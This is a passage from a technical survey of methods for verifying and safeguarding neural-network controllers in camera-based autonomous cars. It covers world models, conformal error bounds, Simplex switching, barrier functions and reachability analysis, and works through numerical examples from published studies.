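The safety property is also hard to define in terms of images. A definition of "a correct image of a track" would have to include images with worn paint and tyre marks but exclude one of a wall with a road printed on it. In their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel colours. It is much easier to specify the result, for example that the estimated distance from the lane centre must be within 10 cm of the true distance.

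Engineers can avoid defining a correct image by starting from one recorded image and proving that small pixel changes barely affect the network's output. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried this with a small robot car on a Lego road. Their network finds the centre of the track in a 112 × 112 pixel image. When they allowed each normalised pixel value to change by 0.001, a verification tool could only place the centre's horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107. With changes of 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image.

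Training the network to resist such changes did not tighten the bounds. They were slightly wider for changes of 0.001 and the same for 0.01. Bukhari and colleagues blame the network's sensitivity, but loose bounds could produce the same result. Of four other tools they tried on the property, one was inconclusive and three stopped with errors. Even a successful proof would cover only tiny changes to one image, and moving the car a few centimetres can change many pixels by far more.

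Researchers have therefore developed several ways to avoid reasoning about every possible image.

| Approach | Proved for every case covered | Assumed or estimated from data |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the camera with an image generator | The car is safe with the generated images | The camera's images have the same effect |
| Bound the error in the estimated position | The car is safe while the error stays within the bound | How often the error stays within the bound |
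| Replace the controller with smaller ones | The car is safe with the smaller controllers | How far the original controller drives from their path |
| Compress the images | The steering command stays within a range | The compressed descriptions represent real images |

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Let s be the car's state, P the camera, C the controller and f the equations of motion. One step of the closed loop is

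s(k+1) = f(s(k), C(P(s(k))))

An engineer can train a neural network to generate the image for any state and use it in place of P. The generator and the controller then form a single network from state to command, with the image as a very wide layer in the middle. The reachability methods for simpler inputs therefore apply again.

Early versions used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Besides the state, a GAN takes random numbers as input, so it can produce several images for one state. These numbers have no physical meaning, and the verifier has to cover every combination of them, including those that produce images no camera would record.

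In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues removed the random numbers from the world model, a learned model that predicts what a system will observe, so that it produces exactly one image for each state. During training, they covered small patches of each image, measured how much the controller's command changed, and gave more weight to the pixels that affected it. They also penalised differences between the controller's commands for real and generated images.

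They tested the model on a car in the CARLA simulator that has to stop behind another car within 2 s. The average error in the brake command, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.025 with their model and 0.123 with a GAN. The bounds on how safely the car stopped were about four times narrower. But the car's simulated path was only slightly more accurate, deviating by 4.45% of the state range instead of 5.26%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

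The group tightens the bounds further by splitting the starting set along whichever dimension changes the controller's commands most. In the braking test, which also varied the strength of the brakes, this settled 44% of the starting set in 800 s, against 39% for the next best method. The camera and controller networks caused most of the looseness in the bounds.

A single image per state is easy to analyse, but it can't represent the same corner at noon and at dusk. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore give their generator a few extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. The verifier covers every combination of these conditions within chosen limits and even allows the light to change between frames, which is stricter than most real driving requires.

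In their braking test, a car starts up to 60 m from an obstacle at up to 30 m/s, and the controller issues 20 commands a second for 11.9 s. The camera images are only 32 × 32 pixels. The group divides the starting states into 10,000 cells and compares its method with an earlier one by Cai and colleagues.

| Image generator | Verification method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
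|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the crashes are weak evidence of a fault in the controller. The modelled car can slow down at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v. The method found crashes in about 35% of the cells, but by that formula, about 32% of the starting states lead to a crash even with full braking throughout.

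On the grey GAN, the program settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells by working backwards from a collision. It showed that the states the car can reach partway through a run don't overlap with those from which a crash could follow. In the colour test, 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells were still waiting for analysis, so its row gives an interim result.

The colour result also uses a perception network that is easier to verify than the one in the original benchmark. In about 10 GPU-hours, the group could verify 120 cells with the easier network but only 10 with the original. However, choosing a network because it is easier to verify can make perception less accurate. The easier network's average distance error was 0.38 m, more than twice the original's 0.17 m.

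All of these proofs cover every case in the modelled loop, but none shows that the generated images match a real camera's. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the missing step as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", m is the model, x the data behind it, w the real system, e its surroundings, and u all four together. If the model satisfies its guarantee Ĝ and the assumption A connecting the model to reality holds, the real system satisfies G. For a world model, A is the assumption that the controller would drive the same way with real images, or closely enough to stay within the proved margin.

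TEA Lab announced that it had transferred guarantees from its deterministic world models to the real image-based system, but the current version of the paper by Geng and colleagues limits the guarantees to the modelled loop and leaves the transfer to future work. Akinwande and colleagues also trained and tested on simulated images, and state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera.

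### Bounding the error in the estimated position

In many cars, a network estimates the position from an image and an ordinary control law does the steering. The proof can then leave out the image altogether. Suppose the car is a distance e from its line, the network's estimate is e + w, and each command corrects half of the estimated distance. The new distance is

e − 0.5(e + w) = 0.5e − 0.5w

If the error w never exceeds 12 cm and the car starts within 12 cm of the line, it stays within 12 cm, because 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. This proof holds for any length of time and any sequence of errors within the bound. A single error of 1 m could move the car 56 cm from its line.

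Mitra and colleagues call such a bound a perception contract. An engineer has to show from data that the network meets the contract, and prove that the rest of the system is safe when the network meets it. A network verifier can't show that the network meets the contract, because the contract compares the network's estimate with the car's true position, and there is no formula for computing that position from the pixels. The data have to come from a simulator or a track with accurate position measurements.

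A contract can allow larger errors in some places or conditions than in others. Engineers can also use it to find a safe operational design domain by narrowing the permitted conditions until the data and the proof agree. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that used this method to find safe ranges of light level and sun angle for aircraft landing by camera.

The largest error matters more here than average accuracy. In the example above, a network that is always off by 8 cm is safe, but one that is usually off by 2 cm and occasionally by 1 m is not. A project described in University of Florida's *Ruchkin Works to Make Cyber-Physical Systems Safer and More Predictable* therefore trains perception networks to satisfy the assumptions of the software that uses their output, even if this sometimes reduces accuracy. The group is demonstrating this on F1/10 cars.

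### Conformal prediction with 99 test runs

Data can support an error bound that holds with a stated probability, but they can't prove that an error will never exceed 12 cm. Conformal prediction is a simple way to calculate such a bound, and it works for any network and any distribution of errors.

Suppose an engineer drives 99 calibration runs, records the largest position error in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 12 cm, the largest error in a new run will be at most 12 cm with a probability of at least 95%.

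The new run brings the number of values to 100. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities, the new value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 95th calibration value only if it lands in one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

In general, with n calibration runs and a permitted failure probability α, the engineer uses the value at position

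k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If k comes out larger than n, there are too few runs. A 95% bound needs at least 19, and a 99.9% bound needs at least 999.

Together, the error bound and the steering proof imply that the car stays within 12 cm of its line throughout a new run with a probability of at least 95%. The proof covers every case in which the errors stay within the bound. The remaining runs, at most 5%, may also be safe, but the proof doesn't cover them.

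The 95% applies to a whole run. If the engineer had calibrated on single images, a 95% bound would allow an average of 3.5 errors above it in a run of 70 images. Images from the same run also tend to have similar errors, so the engineer would learn much less from 99 images of one lap than from 99 laps.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 calibration runs the engineer might have collected. For the set actually collected, the true figure is usually between about 90% and 98%. More runs narrow that range.

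### Why a new track or rain breaks the guarantee

Suppose the 99 values all came from dry runs and ranged from 3 to 15 cm, and that reflections in the rain add 10 cm to each error. Every wet run then has an error of at least 13 cm and exceeds the 12 cm bound. The calculation was correct, but it relied on a new run being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which is not true of a wet run ranked among dry ones. A new track can cause the same problem because its kerbs or background look different. A new controller can too, because it takes the car to different positions, where the camera records different images.

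Mixing the conditions doesn't fully solve this. If 90 calibration runs are dry and 9 are wet, and every wet run has a larger error than any dry run, then the bound, which is the 95th smallest error, is the fifth smallest wet error. If future runs have the same mix of weather, the bound still holds at least 95% of the time on average. But the error in a new wet run is equally likely to take any of ten places among the wet errors, and only the first five are within the bound, so in the rain the bound holds only 50% of the time on average.

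An engineer can calibrate dry and wet runs separately, provided the car can reliably detect which condition applies. Errors also vary within a run, such as between straights and corners, and a single bound has to be wide enough for the worst part. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore calculate different bounds for different states. In a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, these bounds gave significantly smaller reachable sets than bounds that varied only with time.

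A follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), uses a genetic algorithm to choose the regions. The algorithm repeatedly alters and combines candidate divisions and keeps the best. The paper reports less conservative results than earlier methods in two case studies.

Using smaller regions requires more data. If a run can pass through four regions, allowing each bound a 1.25% probability of failure is a simple way to reach 95% overall. By the formula above, this requires at least 79 calibration runs through each region. The engineer should also choose the regions using separate data, because choosing them to suit the calibration errors can make the bounds too narrow.

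### Verifying small controllers in place of a large one

An end-to-end controller does not have to estimate a position, so there may be no position error to measure. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2024) instead suggest approximating the large controller with small ones, verifying those, and adding a statistical bound on the difference.

Suppose the small controllers steer from position and heading, and a proof shows that they keep the car at least 0.45 m from the wall. The engineer then does 99 pairs of runs, each pair with one run using the large controller and one using the small ones. Both runs in a pair start from the same randomly chosen point. For each pair, the engineer records the greatest distance between the two cars at any moment. If the 95th smallest of these distances is 0.10 m, there is at least a 95% probability that the large controller will keep the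 car at least 0.35 m from the wall in a new run.

The proof about the small controllers holds for every starting point, but the combined statement holds only for a starting point drawn at random in the same way as the 99. Even if the combined statement is true, the large controller could crash every time it starts in one narrow part of the starting range, as long as runs rarely begin there.

The size of the statistical margin also shows whether the approximation is useful. If the two cars often ended up 0.5 m apart, the same proof would not rule out hitting the wall, however precise the analysis of the small controllers. An engineer can reduce the difference by adding small controllers for different parts of the track, but this requires more proofs.

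An engineer could use the same comparison to link a world model to a real camera, by measuring the distance between a car driving from real images and a modelled car driving from generated ones. Geng and colleagues mention a statistical bound of this kind as future work on their world models.

### Verifying a compressed description of the image

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) presents SEVIN, a method that verifies steering commands without modelling the car's motion. SEVIN uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The images come from a front camera in CARLA and have 80 × 64 grey pixels, and the encoder reduces these 5,120 values to 8.

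1. Encode the recorded images and group the results by steering command, such as all those for a left turn.
2. Enclose each group in a convex shape, leaving out results far from the group's average.
3. Connect the decoder D to the controller F, so that the combined network F(D(z)) turns the 8 numbers z into a steering command.
4. Use α,β-CROWN to prove that the command stays within the required range for every z in the shape.

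Parameshwaran and Wang checked two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, against five properties. Two "safety" properties require the controller not to steer against the turn shown in an image group. Three "performance" properties require the steering command to stay within a narrower range, such as 0.1 to 0.4. They then trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or added blur, and repeated the checks.

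| Images | NvidiaNet, properties proved | ResNet18, properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 50–150% | no result given | 3 of 5 |
| Blur of 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur of 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur of 5–6 pixels | no result given | 5 of 5 |

Five of the 50 checks on altered images failed, four of them for the range from 0.1 to 0.4. The fifth was of a safety property for ResNet18 at the widest brightness range. The paper counts a property as unsatisfied whenever the tool can't prove it, so a controller that failed a check may still steer correctly.

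Almost every successful check took less than a second. Checking the two safety properties directly on the pixels took 3 to 5 s, about 7 to 11 times as long as with SEVIN. But the two methods check different sets of images, so their times aren't strictly comparable.

The proof covers every point in each shape, including infinitely many unrecorded images. Its usefulness for real driving depends on the autoencoder, because Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller gives nearly the same command for a rebuilt image as for the original. They aim for a difference of about 1%, which they can measure on recorded images but not on every image the camera might produce. Also, a point halfway between two left turns in the compressed description may not represent a realistic left turn.

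The properties are fairly weak. A controller that always steers straight ahead passes both safety properties, because zero counts as neither left nor right, although it would fail two of the performance properties. The grouping of images also needs care, because the paper describes using steering labels from the simulator's autopilot, but one of its formulas groups images by the controller's own command. Under that formula, an image on which the controller steers the wrong way would be put in the wrong group, and the check might not reveal the mistake.

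SEVIN could still help an engineer choose between networks or find lighting conditions that cause trouble. The engineer would have to add the vehicle model and follow the closed loop through time to show that the car stays on the track. Parameshwaran and Wang plan to do this.

### Designing a controller for imperfect perception

All these methods start with a finished controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) instead presents DeepDECS, a method for designing the decision-making part of a controller to account for its perception network's mistakes. DeepDECS suits networks that sort inputs into categories, such as "clear" and "collision course", and controllers with a few possible actions.

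DeepDECS first runs the network on test data and applies quick checks to each answer, such as whether the network's adjusted confidence is at least 80% and whether the answer stays the same under small input changes. It counts how often the network is right for each combination of passed and failed checks. It then puts these frequencies into a Markov model, which lists situations and the probability of moving from one to another, and searches for controllers that meet the requirements in that model. These controllers tend to act on answers that pass the checks and behave cautiously otherwise.

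In the paper's running example, a robot travels between waypoints and must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing its journey without a collision. Its network receives distances, speeds and angles instead of images, but the method needs only the network's outputs and how often they are correct. The group also evaluated DeepDECS in simulation on a system that keeps drivers attentive in partly automated cars.

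Suppose the robot has to pass ten waypoints, and every wrong "clear" causes a collision. If the robot moves only after a "clear" that passes both checks, and such a "clear" is right 99% of the time, the robot finishes safely with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, which just meets the requirement. At 98.5%, the probability is about 0.86, which is too low.

The calculation in the Markov model is exact, but the probabilities it uses are estimated from test data. Mitra and colleagues describe related work that replaces single estimates with confidence intervals, so the final probability includes the uncertainty from a limited test set. The test data must still represent the conditions in which the system will operate, so the intervals don't cover a change in the weather. The model must also account for repeated mistakes, because glare that causes a wrong answer at one waypoint may well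 cause another at the next.

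## Checking and overriding the controller while the car drives

Developers must repeat any proof about a network after retraining it, and a proof about a camera-based controller also relies on assumptions about the images. Another approach leaves the network unproved and uses a simpler program to accept, correct or replace each of its commands before it reaches the steering or brakes. In the highway study, such a program prevented every crash in the emergency-stop test, although the network had failed its own check.

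### The Simplex arrangement

The oldest common design is the Simplex architecture, which has two controllers and a switch. A learned or otherwise complicated controller drives most of the time, and the fallback controller is simple enough to verify but may drive slowly. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

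The switch therefore has to act while the fallback can still keep the car safe. Let S be the set of states from which the fallback can do this indefinitely, and T the time until the next check. In state x, the switch may accept a command u only if two conditions hold:

Reach[0,T](x, u) contains no collision
Reach[T](x, u) lies entirely inside S

Reach[0,T] is the set of states the car could pass through before the next check, and Reach[T] is the set of states it could be in at that check. If both conditions hold, the car will still be in S at the next check. If either fails, the fallback takes over immediately, while the car is still in S. The same reasoning applies at every check, so S is an invariant like the one in the braking proof.

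A switch that always chose the fallback would also be safe, but the car would never benefit from the better-performing learned controller, so the switch should hand over as late as the two conditions allow. A full proof has to cover the fallback and the switch but not the learned controller, so developers can retrain the learned controller without redoing the proof.

### Online reachability on one-tenth-scale cars

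Musau and colleagues built a Simplex system for the F1/10 car. Twenty times a second, their program computes the car's reachable set, assuming the car holds the main controller's proposed command for 1 s. If this set touches a wall, an obstacle or another car's reachable set, a fallback controller takes over. The main controller regains control only after proposing 30 acceptable commands in a row, which takes 1.5 s. This prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

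The program has to finish in a fraction of the 50 ms between commands, so it represents the reachable set with boxes, which are crude but quick to compute. It calculates the highest speed at which each side of a box could move outwards, moves the side at that speed for a short time step, and repeats. For example, if the car's position is known to within 5 cm and its speed to within 0.1 m/s, the box is 10 cm long at the start and 30 cm long after 1 s.

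The program begins with ten time steps. If time remains, it halves the length of each step and starts again, which makes the boxes fit more tightly. Every round gives a valid over-approximation, and further rounds can remove false alarms caused by loose boxes.

On the car's small computer, the calculation took about 10 ms on average and exceeded the 25 ms allowed for each check in at most 0.03% of cases. On a laptop running the simulator, it took about 15 ms and overran in nearly 3% of cases. The smaller computer was faster partly because the physical track was so narrow that the program often found a collision early and stopped that round. The car ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a task will finish, so these measurements don't prove an upper limit on the calculation time.

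The group tested three main controllers in simulation: pure pursuit along the centre line, a program that steers towards the largest gap, and a neural network that imitates pure pursuit from camera images. The cars drove at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles, among opponents travelling at 0.5 m/s. The table totals the published results from five one-minute runs in each of 12 set-ups.

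| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no override | Runs with a collision, Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

Simplex greatly reduced collisions for pure pursuit and the camera network. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the gap follower, but the total in their figures is higher with Simplex than without it. With Simplex, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at 0.5 m/s in the set-ups with fewer cars, where it had none without Simplex. The paper doesn't give a cause. Opponents may have hit the car from behind, because the fallback drives at no more than 0.3 m/s, but this wouldn't explain why the faster runs had no collisions.

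The fallback is a cautious gap follower that stops if anything comes within 0.5 m. Musau's *Research Summary* reports that the ordinary version completed 21 laps in a five-minute time trial without a collision. But nobody had verified the cautious version, so the group says the guarantee covers the reachable sets and not the whole system. In later runs, looking much further ahead eliminated every collision, though it also made the car use the fallback far more.

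*Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (Bogomolov, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of reachable set to plan a path instead of vetoing a command. A model predictive controller works best when the free space is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. Another car on the track makes the free space non-convex, so the method draws straight lines, usually two, that separate the controlled car and its target point from everything the car might hit, including anywhere the opponent could reach. The controller then plans within the space between the lines.

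The group's main method took 0.12 to 0.27 s to choose the best lines, during which a car at 3 m/s travels 36 to 80 cm. A second method took about 0.02 s. An older way of drawing the corridor, without optimisation, took less than 0.0001 s but left up to about a sixth less room when overtaking.

The driving tests were also in simulation and used the slower method. Each set-up had 30 runs of up to a minute. A safety score of 100% means no collisions.

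| Controller | Safety score, two cars | Average speed | Safety score, three cars | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit alone | 100% | 4.70 m/s | 70% | 4.70 m/s |
| Gap follower alone | 38% | 5.29 m/s | 28% | 5.38 m/s |
| Older corridor, pure pursuit target | 47% | 3.00 m/s | 17% | 1.83 m/s |
| New corridor, pure pursuit target | 13% | 3.06 m/s | 30% | 2.75 m/s |
| New corridor, gap follower target | 0% | 0.00 m/s | 0% | 1.19 m/s |

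Bogomolov and colleagues conclude that their method can be safer than the older corridor, especially with more opponents. When pure pursuit chose the target, their method was safer with three cars but not with two. Pure pursuit alone was both safer and faster than either corridor method. The simulator also supplied every car's exact position, so the task would be harder for a real car.

In the two-car runs where the car averaged 0.00 m/s, it hardly moved but still had a collision every time, after 5.5 s on average. The opponent presumably drove into it, but the score doesn't record which car hit the other.

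### Checking each planned path

A full-size race car usually plans several seconds ahead, so a program can check the whole path before the car starts to follow it. *Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions* (Stahl and Diermeyer, 2021) describes such a program, the Supervisor, for a race car at the Technical University of Munich. The Supervisor checks only the path, so the planner can contain a neural network or change with every software update.

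The Supervisor combines separate safety checks, and a path has to pass all of them. One checks whether the path exceeds the limits of tyre grip. For example, a path might require the car to take a bend of 300 m radius at 70 m/s while braking at 15 m/s². Cornering alone requires 70²/300 = 16.3 m/s², so the total acceleration is √(16.3² + 15²), or about 22 m/s². If the tyres can provide only 20 m/s², the path fails, even if it stays on the track and well away from other cars. Other checks test for collisions with the track edge and with moving cars. If the path is newer than the latest data on other cars, the program first updates their estimated positions by assuming they kept a constant speed.

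Opponents' movements are the hardest to account for. A rival that can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s² could be 2.5 m from its expected position after half a second and 10 m away after a second. A check that allowed for every such movement would soon treat the whole track as occupied and prevent overtaking. Stahl and Diermeyer therefore use rule-based reachable sets, which leave out movements that the racing rules forbid. The resulting guarantee holds only if opponents obey those rules.

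In each cycle, the planner gives the Supervisor a racing path and an emergency path that ends in a stop. If both pass the Supervisor's checks, the car follows the racing path and the Supervisor stores the emergency path. If a later racing path fails, the car follows the last emergency path that passed. This fallback requires no new planning during an emergency, so it is available even if the planner has failed. However, the stored path was checked against an earlier view of the traffic, so its safety depends on how well the other cars' movements were predicted.

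This division of work suits ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, which lets engineers split a safety requirement between components. They can then apply much of the strict development and testing to the Supervisor instead of to a complicated planner. *An Open-Source Scenario Architect for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl and Betz, 2020) describes a program built to test the Supervisor, in which users draw dangerous situations by hand. Its examples are a collision between two cars, a car leaving the track and a path with an unsuitable speed through a series of bends. Staging these with real cars would have been expensive and dangerous. However, such tests show whether the Supervisor recognises faults that somebody thought of, and don't measure how often it stops a car needlessly.

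*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* tested path checks with fallback plans in critical city situations recorded from real traffic. The car executed only safe paths, meaning that it wouldn't cause an accident as long as others followed the traffic rules. This held even with a planner that ignored other road users, which left the checks and fallback plans to do all the work of avoiding traffic.

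### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces a bad command completely, whereas a control barrier function can correct it by just enough. A barrier function h(x) is a formula that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. For every safe state, the car must have at least one available command u that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The inequality lets h fall quickly when h is large, but only slowly near zero. If the inequality always holds, h never falls faster than e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. At each moment, the safety filter picks the command closest to the network's proposal that satisfies the inequality.

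Take a car approaching a fixed obstacle at speed v, with distance d left and brakes that deliver at least b. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2b)

With acceleration a, d changes at a rate of −v and v at a rate of a, so ḣ = −v − va/b. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the highest acceleration the filter will allow:

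a ≤ −b + αbh/v

Suppose v = 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s², α = 1 per second and the obstacle is 30 m away. The car needs 25 m to stop, so h = 5 m and the limit is −8 + (1 × 8 × 5)/20 = −6 m/s². If the network outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at 6 m/s² instead. At 60 m from the obstacle, h is 35 m and the limit is +6 m/s², so the filter leaves the same output unchanged. When h reaches zero, the limit is −8 m/s², which is full braking.

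A larger α lets the car brake later and harder. With α = 4, the car 30 m from the obstacle could keep its speed for the moment. But a computer applies the filter at intervals, and if α is too large, the car can lose the ability to stop in time between checks. Suppose α = 20, the filter runs ten times a second, and h is 0.5 m at 20 m/s. The filter then requires braking at only 4 m/s², which makes h fall at 10 m/s. By the next check, h is about −0.5 m and the car can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore has to run often enough for its α or include a margin for the interval, as the braking proof does.

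In *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing*, Hunter and Enyioha (2026) tried a barrier filter on a simulated F1TENTH car. Their controller is a neural process, a type of network that predicts from a few recent examples and estimates its own uncertainty. It was trained to steer using recordings of a gap-following program. A fixed rule sets the speed at 5 m/s when the steering angle is small, and at 3 or 1.5 m/s when it is larger.

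Their h is the shortest distance in the lidar scan minus a margin of up to 10 cm. With L the distance between the axles, δ the steering angle and φ the direction of the nearest obstacle, the filter requires

−v cos φ + (v/L) d sin φ · δ + αh ≥ 0

It then chooses the steering angle closest to the network's. This takes about 0.1 ms, compared with 3.4 ms for the network's control loop. The group tested each controller for five laps on a track that was not in the training data.

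| Controller | Average lap | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-following program (the expert) | 40.3 s | 0.4 |
| Neural process with a built-in steering hint | 40.4 s | 0.4 |
| The same, with the barrier filter | 40.6 s | 0.2 |
| Neural process without the hint | 40.1 s | 0.8 |
| Ordinary network | 39.5 s | 1.2 |

The filter halved the collision rate and added only 0.2 s per lap. But if the averages are per lap, the number of collisions fell from two to one, which could easily be chance. The filter also more than doubled the average rate of steering movement.

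Hunter and Enyioha describe their guarantee as local and instantaneous. They don't claim that the car can never leave the safe set, so the remaining collision doesn't contradict a theorem. However, the steering term in their inequality treats steering as if it immediately changed the car's distance from the nearest wall. Turning on the spot wouldn't change that distance, so steering affects it only after the car has begun to travel in a new direction. If angles to the left are positive, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the term even favours steering towards the nearest wall. Anyone who reuses the formula should check its signs and derive a barrier function that includes the car's heading.

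Engineers can also use barrier functions during training. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* penalizes rate of turn and sideways slide using barrier-style margins, which should reduce the number of corrections a filter has to make.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Finding a barrier function by hand is easy for a car that only brakes, but hard for one that also steers and slides. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one from the equations of motion. Let ℓ(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. The method gives each state x a value

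V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ during the run

This method treats driving as a game in which the controller acts to maintain the car's distance and disturbances, such as poor grip, act to reduce it as much as possible. If V(x) is positive, the car can be driven so that it avoids a collision under any disturbance within the assumed limits. If V(x) is negative, no controller can guarantee that.

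In the braking example, the best command is to brake fully and the worst disturbance is the weakest permitted braking. The car then stops d − v²/(2b) from the obstacle, so V has the same formula as h above. A filter can pass the network's commands through unchanged until V is almost zero and then apply the best command. In principle, no safe filter with the same model and disturbances could intervene later.

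A program usually calculates V on a grid, working backwards from the collisions. With 100 values for each variable, a car described by its x and y position, heading and speed needs 100 million grid points. Adding sideways speed and rate of turn brings this to a trillion. Engineers therefore tend to calculate V in advance for a known track, so the car only looks up the result. Musau and colleagues considered the method attractive for systems with few variables, but knew of no version with strong real-time guarantees.

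In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) replaced the grid with a neural network that estimates the safety value from the car's camera view and speed. This makes the method usable with images, for which a grid would be far too large. They trained a racing controller alongside the network by reinforcement learning and tested the pair in Learn-to-Race, a realistic racing simulator. Their controller broke the safety limits significantly less often than others trained with safety constraints, and it achieved the best results on that benchmark at the time. But the network's estimate can be wrong on an unfamiliar image, in which case the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

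### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can prove | Model needed | Computing time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reachability with Simplex | The proposed command, held for a set time, causes no collision | Motion of the car and its opponents | About 10 ms per check on a small car | Large when the fallback is slow or the model uncertain |
| Checks on each path | The path passes every check, and a checked stop is available | Track map, grip limits, opponents' permitted movements | Real-time operation on a race car, according to Stahl and Diermeyer | None while paths pass; a failed path leads to a stop |
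| Control barrier function | The car never leaves the safe set | Equations of motion and a valid barrier function | About 0.1 ms in Hunter and Enyioha's test | 0.2 s on a 40 s lap in the same test |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | No permitted disturbance can force a collision | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Long calculation beforehand, then a quick look-up | Smallest in principle, if the disturbance limits are realistic |

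The second column describes each method when its conditions hold. None of the experiments above met all of those conditions. Path checks are probably the easiest to add for a team with a conventional planner, because the planner already produces a path and each check is simple to read and test. A barrier function suits an end-to-end network that outputs only the next command.

### How an override can fail

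A check that doesn't look far enough ahead will hand over too late. Musau and colleagues chose a horizon of 1 s because their car could stop in about that time from speeds below 1.5 m/s. At 20 m/s, the same check would look 20 m ahead, but a road car braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. The fallback would take over when the car was 20 m from a wall, and the car would hit the wall at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 20), or about 9 m/s. For a check that assumes constant speed on a straight, the horizon has to be at least v/(2b) plus the time between checks, where v is the car's speed and b is its braking deceleration. v/(2b) is 1.25 s for the road car and 1.75 s for a race car travelling at 70 m/s and braking at 20 m/s².

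Magdici, Ye and Althoff calculate how long a car can follow its planned path before a safe emergency manoeuvre is no longer certain. Their algorithm finds a lower and an upper limit for this time, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. If the limits are 3.2 s apart, five tests narrow the gap to 0.1 s. The result is the last moment when the car can safely switch to an emergency manoeuvre, so it doesn't have to plan a new one at every step.

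Sometimes no available command satisfies the filter's condition. In Hunter and Enyioha's inequality, an obstacle straight ahead makes sin φ zero, so the steering term vanishes and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. At 5 m/s, with α = 2 per second and h = 2 m, this gives 5 ≤ 4, which is false at every steering angle. The filter would have to slow the car down, but it controls only the steering. The braking filter above doesn't have this problem, because full braking always satisfies its inequality while h is positive. But if a second rule limits how hard the car may brake, to protect the car behind, the two rules can conflict. Engineers need to decide in advance which rule to relax when that happens, and the guarantee for that rule is then lost.

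A filter that overestimates grip will also act too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and the filter assumes it can brake at 8 m/s². The filter classifies the car's state as safe until the obstacle is 25 m away, then brakes. If the wet road allows only 6 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

Faulty perception can make the controller and the filter fail together. When reflective surfaces made the lidar miss a wall in the F1/10 corridor, a filter using the same readings would have detected open space and allowed the command. If a controller and a filter each missed one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in a million. With a shared sensor, the figure could stay at one in a thousand. A filter with its own sensor, or at least a different detection method, is therefore much more useful than another calculation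 on the same data. A separate monitor can also check for readings that break the filter's assumptions.

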